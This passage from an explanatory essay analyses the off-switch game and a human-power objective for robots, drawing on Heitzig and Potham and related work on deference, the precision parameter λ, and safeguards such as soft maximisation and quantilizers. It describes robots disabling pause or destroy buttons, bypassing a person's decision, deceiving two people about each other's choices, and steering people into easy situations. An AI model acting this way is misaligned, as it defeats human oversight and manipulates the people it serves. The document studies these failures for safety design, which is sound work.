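gain from deferring = variance of the beliefs × average responsiveness − |expected value| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person becomes to allow the action as its value rises. The last term is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random, for example by a lightning strike. The robot does better by deferring when the person's decision is informative enough to make up for that loss.

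Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original calculation relies on unrealistic assumptions of bell-curve beliefs and logit choice. The main conclusion seems to hold without logit choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled people with bell-curve errors and people who can't distinguish options of similar value. In both cases, a robot facing an imperfect person needs some uncertainty about that person's preferences to have a reason to leave the off switch alone. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned from 30 noisy choices but kept only its best estimate of the preferences never deferred. The exact threshold for deferring still depends on the form of the errors, and Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot knows how noisy the person's choices are.

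A robot with a poor estimate of λ could therefore make the wrong decision about deferring. In the 99% case with payoffs of +$200 and −$100, deferring requires a λ of at least about 0.027 per dollar. A robot that used the λ of 2.4 from the low-stakes card problem in Nairobi would defer, and one that used the 0.025 from the high-stakes version would not.

Underestimating λ is dangerous in the off-switch game because it can lead the robot to bypass the person. In a menu, the same error usually leaves out some useful options. A cautious designer may need one λ for deciding how many options to offer people and a higher one for deciding whether to obey them.

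The human-power objective leads to a similar problem. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Being able to pause the robot adds one bit to a person's power, but the person loses the robot's help while it is paused. If people have 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without, the robot leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects them to press it less than about one time in eleven. By their approximation, this acceptable rate is inversely proportional to the value of the robot's help. The robot usually disables the destroy button. In this example, the chance of a press is the same whether or not there is a good reason to pause, so the robot learns nothing from a press.

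### Incentives to raise λ

When a robot's objective includes a person's λ, the robot can increase that person's measured power by changing λ. Someone with six options gains 0.85 bits of measured power if their λ rises from 2 to 3. Heitzig and Potham note that if λ depends on the situation, the robot has an incentive to choose situations where λ is high.

This would often be welcome, since the robot might explain options more clearly, remove distractions or let people sleep before a big decision. But it could also keep people in situations where choosing is easy. Two options at a λ of 3 give 0.86 bits, while the best menu at a λ of 1 gives only 0.10. A robot would therefore prefer a familiar routine with two choices to a new city where the person is confused, however many goals the city offers. If the robot plans far enough ahead and its model includes learning, it may accept a temporary fall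 in λ, but the result then depends on how well it predicts the effects of practice.

The fixed beliefs in the human model create a similar incentive to mislead. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each attain their goal with probability 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/6 if both defect. If only one defects, that person succeeds with probability 1 and the other with probability 1/3. Each does best by cooperating if they expect the other to defect, so a robot can get both to cooperate by convincing each that the other will defect. This result scores higher under the robot's objective than either outcome in which both have correct beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for gaps between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts.

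Raising the estimate of λ can be easier than raising λ itself. In the menu example, a robot that assumes a λ of 4 predicts 3.80 bits, compared with 1.09 if it uses the true value. If developers trained the whole system to maximise predicted power, training could favour a model that overestimates people's precision. Heitzig and Potham warn of "convenient" but inaccurate models and "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour, and call for independent attempts to break the system. In their 2025 simulation, they trained the model of the person and froze it before training the robot, which removes the most direct route to this problem.

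A subtler bias remains even when the model is frozen. If a robot has noisy estimates of λ for many situations and picks the situation with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high. The less reliable the estimates, the larger this error will be.

The robot's behaviour also affects λ over time. If a robot assumes that a person has a λ of 0.8 and makes their decisions for them, the person misses practice that might have raised their λ, which may then stay low or fall. The robot's estimate would then appear correct partly because the robot acted on it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that predictions used for decisions can influence what they predict. They suggest counterfactual queries, which roughly means having the model predict what would happen if nobody acted on its prediction.

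### Ways to limit the damage

One option is to give the robot a range for λ instead of one number. How much this helps depends on where in its calculation the robot averages over that range. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a person's λ being 2 or 4.

| What the robot averages over the two values of λ | Options it offers | Power if λ is 2 (bits) | Power if λ is 4 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
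| The chance of picking the right option | 36 | 0.13 | 3.74 |
| Power | 19 | 0.69 | 3.43 |
| 2^(−power), which gives low power more weight | 10 | 1.02 | 2.88 |

The first method offers almost no protection to the less precise person, and a designer could easily use it accidentally by averaging predicted behaviour before calculating power. The third method comes within 0.07 bits of the best menu for a λ of 2. It follows from the 2026 objective if the objective's three settings for aversion to inequality and risk are all 1 and the robot treats λ as an unknown fact about the world.

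In the off-switch game, uncertainty about the human's precision, λ, can't replace uncertainty about their preferences. A robot that is sure an action is good gains nothing by deferring, however imprecise it thinks the human is. Making the robot less sure than its evidence justifies would help keep it from disabling the switch, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this also makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

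Another response is to let λ vary with the situation, which would fit the evidence from games much better than a constant but creates the incentive to steer people towards easy choices. A designer could let λ vary when predicting what people will do, but score each plan with the λ they would have had without the robot's interference. That would remove the reward for keeping people in simple surroundings, but also the reward for helping them think more clearly.

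Heitzig and Potham's main safeguard is soft maximisation. The robot follows a logit rule of its own, choosing an action with probability proportional to 2^(b × expected power), where b is the robot's precision. They keep b finite so that the robot doesn't push an imperfect measure to extremes. But soft maximisation does little to correct a wrong λ. If the robot assumes a λ of 4 and b is 5, the value in their simulation, it is about 160 times as likely to offer 54 options as six. Even at b = 1, it is almost three times as likely.

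A low b is also risky, because the robot will sometimes choose a harmful action at random. Heitzig and Potham discuss a robot with access to switches that could destroy the world. It would press them with some small probability. They suggest that the robot plan as if its future self will make many mistakes, but use a higher b when it acts.

The forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes limiting how hard a system optimises according to how reliable its measure of its goal is. It uses a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the best action it can find. If a robot uses one to decide how many options to put on a menu, the result depends on which menu sizes count as ordinary. If designers allow 1 to 54 options, a robot that assumes a λ of 4 and picks from the top half will offer at least 28, which leaves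 a person with a λ of 2 between 0.37 and −0.31 bits. If they allow 1 to 10, it will offer between 6 and 10, and the person will have at least 1.02 bits. Most of the protection then comes from the designers' knowledge of which menus are sensible.
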